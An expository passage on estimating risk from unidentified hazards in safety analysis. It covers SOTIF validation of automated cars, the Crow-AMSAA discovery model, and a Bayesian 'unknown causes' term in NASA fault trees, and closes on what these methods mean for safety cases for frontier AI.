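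Quantifying what the register leaves out is the hard part. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023), a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, mainly examines how the SOTIF standard requires or suggests that manufacturers validate a car quantitatively. It aims to suggest improvements, so the standard probably leaves room for interpretation. Testing alone is impractical for the most demanding targets. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an automated car that is allowed to cause a death at most once in ten billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

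Estimates of the Good–Turing type need far fewer miles, because they use scenarios and not deaths. In a German research project that ended in 2025, the reliability consultancy JHP worked on a statistical method for the risk from driving scenarios that exist within a car's operating domain but that nobody has identified. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), its final report, says that it succeeded in applying an approach from reliability engineering. The methods it lists include the Crow–AMSAA model, which suits this purpose. The model assumes that the number of different problems found after driving a distance $t$ grows as

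$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta},$$

where a $\beta$ below 1 means that discoveries are slowing down.

Suppose test drivers have found 40 kinds of hazardous scenario after 10,000 km and 80 after 40,000 km. Four times the distance gave twice as many kinds, so $\beta$ is 0.5. At 40,000 km the drivers are finding a new kind about once every 1,000 km, and in the next 40,000 km they should find about 33 more. A manufacturer could keep testing until the rate was low enough, but the curve describes discoveries on the roads the drivers used, and if the cars move to a city with trams, the rate rises again. Like Good–Turing, the curve counts a scenario that scratches a bumper the same as one that kills a pedestrian.

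### Adding a term for unknown causes

Another approach is to put the missing causes into the risk model as an item of their own. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a conference paper with NASA sponsorship, do this for fault trees. Beside the listed causes of "the system fails", the analysts add a box called "unknown failure causes", joined by an OR gate. If the known causes have total probability $P_K$ and the unknown ones $P_U$, and the two are independent, the system fails with probability

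$$P_T = P_K + P_U - P_K P_U,$$

and therefore

$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}.$$

The size of the box, $P_U$, depends on $P_T$, an estimate of the total risk made independently of the fault tree. Everett and Dezfuli estimate $P_T$ from similar systems. The best rockets so far have failed about once in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new one fails less than once in 500. If $P_T$ is one in 500 and the fault tree gives one failure in 2,000 launches, then $P_U$ has to be about one in 670. Three quarters of the risk is then in the box, which lists no specific causes.

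Everett and Dezfuli argue that leaving the box out is also a guess, because it amounts to setting $P_U$ to zero, the most optimistic value available. They are answering the objection a critic could raise, that including the box looks like poor engineering because it replaces the analysts' calculation with a guess.

Everett and Dezfuli also express the gap as a completeness factor, $P_K / P_T$, the share of the true risk that an analysis has found. It averages 0.3 in their worked example. They call this roughly consistent with guidelines in NASA's *System Safety Handbook* for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure. The Space Shuttle was one such system, and its early risk estimates fell far short of the risk NASA later calculated. A project can use this factor to set a margin. If it can tolerate one loss in 500 launches and expects its analysis to find 30% of the risk,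 the risks from the listed causes must add up to no more than about one loss in 1,700 launches.

In the example, the analysts initially put the total risk at about 30%, and their fault tree gives 10%. Combining these figures with the completeness factor gives 32%. The system would look acceptable with very high confidence if they used only the fault tree, but it probably isn't acceptable at the combined figure. However, 10% divided by 0.3 is already 33%, so the result is close to what the analysts assumed. The method mainly makes them state their assumptions about completeness and apply them consistently.

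NASA says such a margin covers "unknown and underappreciated" risk. The margin therefore allows for causes missing from the register and for wrong probabilities assigned to listed causes, and nobody has to separate the two.

Everett and Dezfuli expect successful operation to shrink the unknown box a lot but hardly change the estimates for known causes, which engineers have usually measured already. If engineers discover a new cause, they can move its share of the risk from the box to the tree. The total need not rise, so a team isn't penalised for finding a hazard, as it can be when a safety case is scored by the fraction of doubts resolved. Everett and Dezfuli also recommend boxes at every level of the tree, with larger ones for immature technology, so that managers can see which subsystems are most likely to have undiscovered hazards.

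These methods work best for systems that resemble earlier ones. Rocket designers have decades of launches to consult, and even a new airliner shares much with earlier models. Barrett and colleagues wanted developers of frontier AI to express their confidence in a safety case as a probability, but hardly any similar safety cases have been tested by years of use, so there is little evidence of how often a stated 95% turns out to be justified. Everett and Dezfuli advise starting from a prior that assumes very little and updating it with whatever evidence exists. For a first-of-its-kind system, that means a large allowance for what the register leaves out, and an upper limit on risk that stays close to the doubt about the safety case until the system has an operating record.
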